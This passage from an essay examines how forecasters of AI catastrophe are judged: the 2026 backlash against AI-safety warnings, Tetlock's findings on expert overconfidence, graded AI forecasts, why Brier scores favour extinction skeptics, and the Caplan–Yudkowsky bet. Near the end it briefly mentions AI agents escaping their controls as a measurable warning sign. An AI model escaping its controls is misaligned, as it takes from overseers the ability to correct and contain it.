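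People who warned of AI catastrophe regained attention in 2026. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes people admitting "out loud" in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, that AI might kill everyone. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. But that September also saw a campaign against those who had given the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says the campaign's arguments had persuaded several politicians and even the White House. Critics of the warnings had been wrong about a stall in 2025, but they evidently still found a powerful audience a year later.

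### Fame, accuracy and keeping score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of whether experts face consequences for bad predictions. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. The experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues, and more overconfident.

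Tetlock borrowed the old terms "hedgehogs" for experts who explained everything with one big idea and "foxes" for those who drew on several. The hedgehogs made worse forecasts but were more quotable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Battle of Two Hedgehogs* applies the term to both Ehrlich and Simon, who are a useful pair of examples because only Ehrlich was an alarmist. Producers may have preferred confident guests, who were already less accurate, so fame may not have made Tetlock's experts worse.

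Experts who got things wrong seldom admitted it. Some said they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it. People who warn about AI can easily use any of these excuses, and skeptics whose predictions fail can say that the new system still isn't really intelligent.

Scoring forecasts makes such excuses harder. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes around 2054, roughly 28 years too late. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but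 he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

The results depend on which predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records some of the loudest claims about AI, and by September only one of the five with a verdict had come true. Its misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd mostly scored forecasts from surveys and panels, which famous people with something to sell are less likely to dominate. The two results are compatible, since AI can improve faster than most experts expect and still more slowly than its most excited promoters promise. Hinton's mistake doesn't seem to have hurt him much either, as he won a Nobel Prize three years after his deadline.

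Scores work much less well for the catastrophe itself. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose again that the true risk is 1% a year, and that a worried forecaster says 1% while a skeptic says 0.01%.

| | Quiet year | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
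| Forecaster who says 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Skeptic who says 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |

The skeptic scores slightly better than the accurate forecaster in every quiet year. If the catastrophe happens, the skeptic scores about 0.02 worse, which cancels the advantage from 197 quiet years. The accurate forecaster will therefore score better on average over many centuries. But if the catastrophe is extinction, the skeptic will always be ahead in the recorded scores, because nobody will be left to record the last one.

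Forecasters can still make scored predictions about steps along the way, such as how soon AI can do a researcher's job or how often AI agents escape their controls. Skeptics and alarmists could agree beforehand which results should change their minds. This would have helped Pinker and Alexander, who disagreed about both the pace of progress and its danger. But a good record of predicting the pace would not show that someone understood the danger, just as superforecasters' success in geopolitics didn't carry over to AI. If companies slow down because of a warning, nobody will find out whether the forecast of what would happen without a slowdown was right.

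People can bet on extinction if the pessimist is paid in advance, since nobody could collect afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. But this is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people who expect the world to survive have borrowed at higher rates, so accepting these terms is only weak evidence that someone expects extinction.
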